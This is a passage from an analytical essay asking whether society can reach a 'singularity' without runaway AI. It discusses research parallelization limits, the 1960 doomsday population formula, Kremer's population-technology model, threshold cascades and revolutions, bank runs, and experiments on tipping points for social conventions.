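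Adding more workers has limits too. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams doing the same work produce one set of ideas between them. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Useful research effort therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up their work, coordinating it and putting the results together. Trammell calls these means "parallelization technology", and distinguishes three outcomes once AI does the research:

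- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, an explosion goes ahead as in the usual models.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

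Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable. For human researchers, though, much of what he describes is institutional. Firms divide up work, journals report what others have already done, and technical standards let strangers make parts that fit together. So a limit on the machine explosion also leaves room for social change, since a society that coordinated better could get more from the people and machines it already had. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and if so, better coordination would have added little in the past. It might matter much more if AI were frozen at a level where millions of copies could do useful research.

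People seem to coordinate badly. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who, led by four chess masters, chose their moves together in an online forum. This suggests that large groups waste much of their members' ability, although one game is weak evidence and chess may suit a single mind unusually well.

Yudkowsky argues that intelligent agents look for ways round bottlenecks, or the world economy would have stopped growing when it ran short of wheat in 1200. Those agents were farmers and merchants, so his argument applies at least as well to societies as to machines. It is weaker when the bottleneck is deliberate. Parliaments debate a bill several times so that nobody can rush it through, and no inventor can get round that. But a parliament can suspend its own procedure with one vote, whereas the physical limits that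 Thorstad lists for computing, such as transistors only about ten atoms wide and chip factories that cost billions of dollars, cannot disappear so suddenly.

### One step or many

To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

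Diminishing returns are also an objection to the idea of runaway institutional improvement. The first stock exchange made an enormous difference, but that is no reason to expect as much from the fiftieth revision of its rules.

The objection does not apply to sense (b), which needs only one large step. If a small event brings down a government and its successor replaces the courts, the army and the currency, nobody has to show that the process would continue through another hundred rounds. Thorstad also says that claims with a low prior probability need strong evidence. Growth through several orders of magnitude has a low prior probability, but sudden institutional collapse is less improbable, as the end of the Hungarian pengő illustrates.

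### Intelligence as a property of civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay that Yudkowsky's reply quotes at length. Chollet holds that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. In Chollet's view, a single superhuman machine could not design its own successor, just as a single human cannot, because civilisation as a whole does that work.

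If much of our intelligence lies in shared tools and institutions, as Chollet argues, this weakens Good's argument, which starts from one very clever machine. It also strengthens the social case, because reorganising those tools and institutions might raise our intelligence while brains and machines stay the same. But Chollet denies that civilisation explodes either. He thinks that it has been improving itself for a very long time and that progress has been roughly linear, because bottlenecks and counter-reactions grow along with it. Someone who believes in a social singularity can therefore agree with him about where intelligence lies, but has to reject his claim that progress stays roughly linear.

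Yudkowsky disputes both. He addresses where intelligence lies by citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days, without studying human games, and surpassed everything human players had learned. Since that machine didn't need civilisation's knowledge of Go, he sees no strong reason why another would need its knowledge of how to do science. The comparison is weaker for institutions, because every game of Go ends with a clear winner, while it is rarely clear whether a political reform has succeeded.

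On speed, Chollet and Yudkowsky measure different things. Chollet finds about as much progress in physics in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but replies that world economic output has grown exponentially. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction, so the same history can show exponential growth on one measure and linear growth on another. Neither kind of growth has a singularity in sense (a).

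Yudkowsky attributes the slow pace of science to human bureaucracies obstructing their own work. If he is right, better institutions could speed up science without smarter minds, which is what metascience researchers are trying to achieve. The patent evidence makes this approach somewhat less promising, because it shows no sign that American firms' research has become less productive.

### Where the technological question stood in late 2026

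In July 2026 Elon Musk joined Sam Altman in claiming that the singularity had arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its foothills.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that neither Altman nor Musk had defined the word and that none of the usual definitions had been met. Good's standard was a machine far beyond any human, but by Marcus's count, existing AI could do at most two of ten expert-level tasks. That count dates from the summer, and AI has advanced quickly since. Marcus also pointed to companies that were quietly rehiring people after boasting of replacing them with AI, and he doubted that a singularity would come this decade.

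Marcus also argued that AI had not escaped human control, because people could still switch it off and failed to do so mainly out of greed. This is a good reply to Altman, but it is less reassuring about society. If competition keeps people from stopping a technology they could stop, collective decision-making has failed, which is the subject of sense (c).

Forecasts moved earlier during the year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A mid-year update from the project moved the dates only slightly earlier, but the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them because their model and evidence had improved.

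Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #193* that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Two weeks later, in *AI #195*, he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not.

AI that could replace AI researchers would come close to satisfying Good's premise. Whether the acceleration then sustained itself would depend on how fast ideas became harder to find, how well the systems worked in parallel, and whether people deliberately slowed the work. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the most likely obstacle to a singularity was active prevention or a lack of motivation. If fear of the technology produced that obstacle, it could itself be a social singularity in sense (d).

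### Which arguments carry over

In this table, an argument "reverses" if a reason to doubt a technological singularity becomes a reason to expect a social one.

| Argument | Premise | Does it apply to society? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers build better designers (Good) | The ability that improves also does the improving | Partly: science and markets compound at a steady rate, constitutions hardly at all |
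| Proportional gains (Chalmers) | Each generation improves on the last by at least the same factor | No: institutions are slow to test and have no agreed scale |
| Unpredictability (Vinge) | Greater minds are in charge | Yes for sense (b), but from a different cause: people react to forecasts |
| Ideas get harder to find (Bloom and colleagues) | Each discovery uses up an easy one | Yes for progress, no for upheaval |
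| Bottlenecks (Thorstad) | Some part of the process stays slow | Yes for sense (a); reverses for sense (c), where slow institutions fall behind |
| Limits on parallel work (Trammell) | Coordination improves too slowly | Reverses in part: institutions can improve coordination without better machines |
| No evidence of sustained growth (Thorstad) | An explosion needs many successive gains | Yes for sense (a), no for sense (b), which needs one step |
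| Intelligence lies in civilisation (Chollet) | No single mind can improve itself much | Reverses, unless civilisation's progress is also linear |

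## Has social growth ever headed for a singularity without AI?

World population is the best historical candidate for a singularity in sense (a), where a fitted curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Until the 1960s, it tended to grow faster the larger it became, and in 1960 three researchers calculated when it would become infinite if this pattern continued. The date they calculated, Friday 13 November 2026, has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

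### The doomsday formula

In their forecast, published in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot suggested that a human population's percentage growth rate might rise with its size. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and space. But people can communicate, so they can form coalitions and face nature almost as a single player. A large population might then feed and protect its members better than a small one.

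They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year, so the bracket is the number of years left. The exponent is so close to 1 that population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. This corresponds to an r of about 2 in the general growth equation. The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent.

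The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was probably a joke. The paper also calculates that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the formula with later figures. The economist Michael Kremer compiled the estimates up to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for July 2026.

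| Year | Estimated population | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 95 million |
| 1000 | 265 million | 187 million |
| 1500 | 425 million | 362 million |
| 1900 | 1.63 billion | 1.48 billion |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 2.79 billion |
| 1990 | 5.33 billion | 5.03 billion |
| July 2026 | 8.30 billion | about 475 billion |

For the year 1, the formula gives little more than half the later estimate. The close fit found in 1960 therefore depended partly on which estimates for ancient times were available then.

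Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, dates the departure to the early 1970s, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it around 1993. The first date reflects the growth rate and the second reflects total population. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0 per cent a year, faster than the formula's 1.6 per cent. In the 1970s both grew by about 1.9 per cent a year, and in the 1980s population grew by 1.8 per cent and the formula by 2.4. But population started the 1980s well ahead, so the formula didn't overtake it until the mid-1990s. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. Somebody checking the forecast in 1990 could have thought it very successful,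 although the pattern of growth had changed some fifteen years earlier.

### Why population accelerated

Von Foerster and his colleagues said little about how coalitions raise growth. Kremer supplied a mechanism. First, any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a population with twice as many potential inventors produces twice as many ideas for everyone. Second, for most of history better technology supported more people instead of making each person richer, as Thomas Malthus had argued. If a better plough raised incomes, more children survived, and the larger population brought incomes back down.

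In symbols, A is the level of technology and p is population:

(1/A) dA/dt = gp

(1/p) dp/dt = (1/(1 − α)) × (1/A) dA/dt

The first equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people, with g as research output per person. In the second, α is the elasticity of output to the number of workers when land is fixed. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1 per cent better supports 3 per cent more people. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

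dp/dt = (g/(1 − α)) p²

The exponent is 2, so growth is hyperbolic. This result doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. Kremer also considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and so a shrinking percentage. The exponent then falls to about 1.67, which is still enough for a singularity.

Across 37 periods from a million BC to 1990, he found that the population grew about half a percentage point faster per year for each additional billion people. From 3 billion people in 1960, that slope alone would take the population to infinity by about 2023.

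This loop depends on tools as well as people, so it isn't purely social. But people did all the inventing, and the number of inventors grew because people had children. If the loop was real, society was heading for a singularity that required technology but not AI.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate whatever the cause, so Kremer looked for separate populations to compare. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

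By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

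The evidence is weaker than these odds make it look. There are only five regions, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more neighbouring societies to copy from. The model also fits the numbers less well than the ranking. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, while the estimate he uses is 0.36. Setting the model this way also required a population effect about six times as strong as the one in his long-run data. The test gives some support to the idea that more people produce more technology, but it can't establish the exponent, which determines whether there is a singularity.

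The Malthusian half of the loop has better support. Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) found that in the centuries before 1500, countries with better technology or more productive land had denser populations, but their living standards were barely higher.

### How the loop broke

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people could curb population growth before famine did. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to keep the average family at just above two children, but expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. No world authority ever set one up, although some governments limited births, China's most strictly. The average number of children per woman fell anyway, from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

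In Kremer's explanation, technology improved faster and faster as population grew, and population had to grow equally fast to keep incomes from rising. Eventually people could not have children quickly enough, so incomes rose. Above a certain income, families chose to have fewer children. Parents who earn more lose more income when they take time off work to raise children, and they may prefer to spend more on educating each child. With fewer births, even more of the benefit of new technology went into raising incomes, which reduced births further.

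The loop was therefore limited by the minimum turn length in Ord's theorem, and would not have reached a singularity even if families had kept having as many children as possible. The fall in births also broke the loop, because new ideas no longer led to more people.

Higher incomes may not be the whole explanation. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick report that the recent fall in birth rates has been greatest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They found that none of the usual mechanisms could account for this pattern, and conjecture that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also estimate that in 2026, the year of the supposed singularity, the global birth rate is probably below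 the level needed to replace the population. The population is still growing because large generations born earlier are now having children. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (Foxen, 2024, *Growing or shrinking?*), while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

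For sense (a), this is a clear example of a curve that fitted for a long time and then bent. The change behind the bend greatly affected marriage, work and old age almost everywhere, but it took decades and happened mostly through private decisions about family size. The trend broke, as a reader of the 1960 paper could rightly have expected, but without a catastrophe.

### One curve or several jumps?

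It is also possible that world output never followed a single curve. Robin Hanson (2000) described it as a sequence of exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry), each growing roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. None of these modes has a singularity, but over a long period a few increasingly steep exponentials look much like a hyperbola, especially when the data are sparse.

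The early data are very sparse. Population figures from before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and figures for output are weaker still. Hanson's series uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, who filled in earlier periods using the relation between population growth and income that held from roughly 1850 to 1950. So the similarity between early output and early population is hardly independent confirmation of the growth pattern.

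In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 BC and 200 BC, but by less than 0.06 per cent a year between AD 1 and AD 800, when there were more people. On a smooth hyperbola, growth should have sped up. Kremer attributes such episodes to shocks, such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests in later centuries, and points out that average growth over longer periods does rise, from under 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037 per cent by the year 1 and 0.073 per cent by 1600. But a jump in growth when farming began would explain the first of these increases, which is much the larger, equally well.

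The dispute revived in 2020, when a study by David Roodman for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy fitted an accelerating curve to world output over the past 12,000 years. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tested the claim that the growth rate has been proportional to the size of the economy, and rejected it. Roodman replied in the comments that a singularity does not require strict proportionality. He writes the growth rate as a constant times y^B, where y is the size of the economy. B is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for von Foerster's kind. Any B above 0 leads to a singularity, and Roodman estimates B at about 0.55.

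Roodman is right about the mathematics, but fitting one value of B to the whole period assumes that a single process drove growth throughout, which Garfinkel's side doubts. The data probably can't settle this, because there are only a few dozen uncertain figures and most of the reliable ones come from the past three centuries. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration, which seems fair. If the jumps are real, sense (a) loses its best example, but each jump becomes a candidate for sense (b).

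Other writers have found hyperbolas in much longer histories. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea, plotted 27 milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. He called their acceleration exponential, but Korotayev shows that it is hyperbolic, with the number of milestones per year close to 2 divided by the years remaining until 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, compiled from entirely different sources, gives almost the same curve with a date of 2027. Korotayev was struck that von Foerster's formula also gives 2027, and concludes that evolution on earth has followed a simple law for four billion years. He expects the acceleration to slow down around that date, as population growth did, and thinks the slowdown has already begun.

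The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people choose the milestones. They know much more about the last century than about the Jurassic, so their lists become sparser further back. If someone picks events from about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, the list will produce a hyperbola that ends close to the present, whatever happened in between. A scholar making such a list in 1700 might have found a singularity in the eighteenth century. Using different sources doesn't remove this bias, since both compilers were looking back from about the year 2000. The date also depends on the method, and Panov's own calculation put it in 2004. Population figures are better evidence because they don't depend on a choice of milestones, although researchers have to guess how many people there were.

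### The Industrial Revolution as a singularity

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the singularity has already happened. He thinks it was the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. In his view, that period had everything people expect of a singularity: technology that nobody could extrapolate, upheaval in how people lived and thought, the collapse of old limits of distance and time, and the joining of people to machines. He also counts markets and bureaucracies as the expected vast inhuman intelligences, which process information on a scale no person can follow and operate without regard for the people inside them.

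The economic record supports him on the size of the break. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the economist Charles Jones starts from the fact that living standards rose very little for thousands of years and then increased dramatically in less than two centuries. According to Kremer, growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year over the nineteenth century. Vinge required a superhuman mind, so this would not meet his definition of a singularity unless he counted a market as such a mind.

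Sense (b) also requires a small cause that could have tipped society either way. In the simple population loop, no small cause matters much. If James Watt had died young, a large enough population would have produced another engineer before long, and the takeoff would have come slightly later. The case for a tipping point is stronger if the takeoff also depended on particular laws or political settlements that could easily have gone differently. Britain industrialised first although China had many times its population, so local conditions must have mattered as well as the number of inventors. But this doesn't show that those conditions were finely balanced, and a process that took several generations looks more like gradual change than the sudden fall of Maxwell's balanced rock.

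The Industrial Revolution comes closer in sense (c). British mill owners began using steam to drive cotton machinery in the 1780s, but Parliament did not appoint factory inspectors until 1833. Manchester, by then one of the largest towns in the country, had no MP of its own until the Reform Act of 1832. For about half a century, the institutions that should have made collective decisions about the new industry barely represented the places where it operated.

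But the delay didn't keep growing, as a singularity in this sense would require. Parliament passed more factory acts and extended the vote, and towns built sewers. By the end of the century, governments had inspectors, statistics and telegraphs, and could respond to industrial problems much faster than in 1800. On Shalizi's account, bureaucracies were part of the singularity, but they also let society catch up with it. This came too late for the many people who had spent their whole working lives during the delay.

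### Institutions or machines?

The more the Industrial Revolution was due to institutions, the more it counts as a social singularity. Kremer finds some statistical evidence of a break around 1800, but only if he leaves out the most recent decades. He offers two explanations. Social and economic changes may have made each person more productive at research, or a group of related inventions may have become possible at about the same time. The population figures are consistent with both explanations.

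Jones tried to separate the causes with a simulated economy that includes the loop between people and ideas, along with a measure of how well institutions reward invention, for example through property rights. In the simulation, the rising share of output that went to inventors was arguably the most important factor in the change to modern growth. This is the strongest quantitative argument for the social side, but it depends on the model. Nobody measured that share in the Middle Ages, so Jones had to infer it from the growth it was supposed to explain.

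The answer also depends on what is being compared. Kremer contrasts Belgium with Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), which had more people but was much poorer. Both could draw on the same world stock of inventions, and he attributes Belgium's wealth to its education and social institutions. Institutions, then, account for most of the gap between two countries in the same year. But the stock of inventions changed enormously between 1700 and 1990, and no reform could have given Belgium modern incomes with the tools of 1700.

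Even over time, institutions and technology are hard to separate as causes, because each produced the other. Patent law gave inventors a reason to build machines. The machines enriched manufacturers, who demanded seats in Parliament and then laws that suited industry. Factory owners also had to reorganize work before the machines brought much benefit, and had to do so again with electricity. An economist can give institutions and technology separate terms in an equation, but there is no historical case in which one changed while the other stayed fixed.

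The Industrial Revolution can serve as an example only if "without a technological singularity" allows technology to advance quickly, as long as it doesn't sustain its own acceleration. Machines improved throughout the period, so it wouldn't qualify if the phrase meant that technology stands still. Even on the looser reading, the example is complicated because machinery had positive feedback of its own by 1800. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them, and machine tools cut the parts for more accurate machine tools, though people still had to design every improvement.

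## How can a society change suddenly while its technology stays the same?

A society can change suddenly through a threshold cascade, a chain reaction in which each person acts once enough others have. A cascade can transform a society within weeks, using the tools it already has. Institutions and machines both change over a century, which makes their effects hard to separate, but machines hardly change over a few weeks. Cascades are the best candidates for a singularity in sense (b), where a small cause remakes institutions, and they could happen even if AI capability were frozen.

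### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

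Suppose that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. Somebody still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both cases, Granovetter suggests that a newspaper would blame the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

The general rule is

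r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of people rioting after round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when everyone who would join at its current size has already joined.

Thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. With a standard deviation of 12, the equation gives a riot that stalls at four people. With 13, everybody has joined after twelve rounds, but only 12 people are rioting after seven, so somebody watching at that point would have little reason to expect the rest to join.

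Chance can also make similar groups of people behave very differently. Suppose that a city has equal numbers of people with each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and that crowds of 100 gather there at random. Granovetter calculated that 37 per cent of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 per cent would contain one instigator but nobody willing to go second. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city might produce a large riot. A researcher who compared the crowds afterwards would be wrong to attribute the difference to a grievance, because it came from chance.

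### Does one person matter in a whole country?

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) modelled people who sometimes join too early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. In groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, where the average threshold was 25 and the standard deviation 12.2, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly. With errors, every cascade reached nearly everyone within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

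The errors help a riot spread because a large group nearly always contains somebody who acts out of character and joins when the riot would otherwise have stalled. They can even start a cascade in a group with no instigators. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

This makes the single decisive person less important in a large society. Maxwell's rock on the mountainside needs only a little frost to fall, and there is frost every winter, so its fall depends on how loosely it sits. Similarly, a country has plenty of potential triggers, and whether one brings down the government depends mostly on how willing everyone else is to follow. A slight change in that willingness could still have an enormous effect, as in sense (b).

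These models also assume that people can see what everybody else is doing. When Granovetter's team made friends more influential than strangers, a crowd with evenly spaced thresholds most often produced a single rioter. Cascades may therefore be rarer than the simple model implies.

### Hidden preferences and the revolutions of 1989

Nobody can know a country's thresholds in advance, and people under a repressive government have good reason to hide them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) based a theory of revolution on this concealment. People may misrepresent their private opinion of the government in public, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Supporting the government in public brings rewards, but pretending makes people uncomfortable, and more so the more they dislike the government. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer and more rewarding,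 so each person has a point at which they stop pretending.

People can turn against a government privately for years while everyone still praises it in public. Each person who grows angrier becomes a little readier to switch sides, but this doesn't show until someone else switches first. Then a minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can lead one group after another to join it.

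Kuran's evidence is mainly that well-informed people failed to see revolutions coming. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, were looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out the following April. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would die before the revolution came to Russia, but it began within weeks.

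These revolutions looked inevitable afterwards. Once people lose their fear, they describe grievances they had kept quiet about, which gives historians plenty of causes to cite. Kuran thinks this is why revolutions that were so hard to foresee seem easy to explain in hindsight.

He applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that East Europeans, by hiding their hostility, had misled everyone, including themselves, about how strong their governments were. In Leipzig, as Smith describes in *Revolution Revisited*, only a handful of people marched after the Monday peace prayers in early September 1989. The numbers grew week by week into the hundreds of thousands. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 residents for *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* and found that political rather than economic discontent was a major reason for taking part. The Berlin Wall opened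 on 9 November. By the following October, East Germans had a new currency, new laws and a different state.

East Germans had the same telephones in the autumn of 1989 as in the spring, and many had watched West German television for years. So 1989 is strong evidence that a society can remake its institutions within about a year without new technology. It is weaker evidence that a small cause can set off such a change. The Soviet Union had stopped using force to keep allied governments in power, and Hungary had opened its border with Austria, which let thousands of East Germans leave. These large changes probably made everybody readier to protest at the same time.

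The theory is also hard to test, because hidden preferences can explain any revolution after it happens. According to Opp, surveys from 1990 suggest that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of success, which fits poorly with the idea that the outcome surprised everybody. But people questioned after a victory may remember being more confident than they were, a kind of hindsight that Kuran describes. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020), which tested his model with computer simulations, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare.

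### Two stable outcomes

The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed similar models in the 1970s, listed bank runs and revolutions among their applications. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same preferences can lead to several stable outcomes. Bank runs are the clearest example, and Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard account of them in 1983.

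Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100 in a bank. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and has lent out the other $8,000. Borrowers will repay $9,000 next year, including interest, but if the bank has to sell the loans today, it gets only $4,000 for them. If nobody withdraws early, the bank will have $11,000 next year, enough to repay the depositors with interest. If everyone tries to withdraw today, it can raise only $6,000, so it pays the first 60 people in the queue and the other 40 get nothing.

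The tipping point is 28 withdrawals. By then the bank has used its cash and sold a fifth of its loans. The remaining loans will bring in $7,200, exactly what it owes the other 72 people, so one more withdrawal leaves it short. A depositor should therefore wait if they expect fewer than 28 others to withdraw, and run if they expect more. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, as some expectations about AI might be, and depositors can switch from one to the other without any change in the bank. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, so in the model the insurer never has to pay.

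Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, failed in a bank run in March 2023. On 8 March it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. The two sums together were more than four-fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. In 2008, depositors at Washington Mutual, a larger bank, had taken about ten days to withdraw $17 billion.

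Smartphones and online banking probably explain much of the difference in speed, but customers had used both for years before 2023. The technology made a fast run possible, but depositors' fear of one another's withdrawals caused it. The bank was also less sound than the one in the model. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and government insurance covered only a small part of its deposits, so customers had good reasons to worry.

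### How large a minority can overturn a convention?

In riots and runs, people act because others are acting. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on how many people have to hold out for something new before everyone else switches to it. It involved 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, participants met a random partner, and both typed a name for a face on the screen. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only the names that they and their partner had typed, and didn't know how many people were in the group. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

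Minorities that made up 21 per cent or less of their group failed, and those that made up 25 per cent or more succeeded. In the five groups with the smaller minorities, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the others, and a minority of 31 per cent won over everyone. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

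A rough calculation shows where this figure comes from. Participants behaved as if they remembered about their last 12 partners and used whichever name had come up most often. Suppose 20 per cent of a large group always use the new name. By chance, a few of the others will meet mostly new-name users and switch, but the share of them using it at any time stops growing before it reaches 2 per cent. If the minority is 25 per cent, about 3 per cent of the others switch at first. That makes the new name more common, so the share who switch rises to 5 per cent, then 7, and eventually nearly 100. The calculation puts the dividing line at about 24 per cent, close to the 24.3 per cent that Centola and colleagues found in simulations of large populations.

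The threshold is lower if people have shorter memories, and somewhat higher if they are biased towards the old name. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value. Their participants had no attachment to a name they had only just adopted, and they lost money whenever they disagreed on one, so getting them to rename a face was much easier than getting people to replace a court system.

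Later work supports the existence of tipping points better than it supports any particular threshold. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, report estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent, although these come from settings as different as mass protest and women's representation in politics. They also describe a 2021 experiment with groups of 12, in which two to four members were computer programs that first supported one option and then switched to another. Some groups followed quickly, some after a delay, and some never did. The participants tended to stick with their own last choice but also to follow rising trends. A model that left out either tendency could not reproduce the range of results.

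Theoretical estimates of the critical minority also vary widely. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that it can be very small when people meet in groups and are reluctant to change their views. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives a typical range of 20 to 30 per cent in the work of Centola and his collaborators.

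In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), committed minorities overturned naming conventions among AI language models, as they can among people. How large the minority had to be depended on which name it was trying to replace, and one population abandoned a weaker name without any committed minority. So even if AI capability stopped advancing, groups of existing systems could still change their collective behaviour, perhaps much faster than people do.

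A movement cannot easily tell how close it is to the tipping point. Centola told Scientific American that little effect is visible even at 24 per cent, which can discourage people and lead them to give up just before they would have succeeded. Outsiders can also wrongly treat a convention as permanent because every challenge so far has failed.

Footbinding in China looked permanent in this way. Parents bound their daughters' feet partly because unbound women were less desirable as wives, so a family that stopped on its own put its daughter at a disadvantage. Ye and Zino report that the government began trying to abolish the practice in 1665, but in the northern countryside most women still had bound feet at the start of the twentieth century. From the 1910s it disappeared within about 30 years. Technology was also changing, however. Factory-made cloth was reducing the value of the handwork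 that girls did at home, which may have weakened the custom too.

### Remote work in 2020

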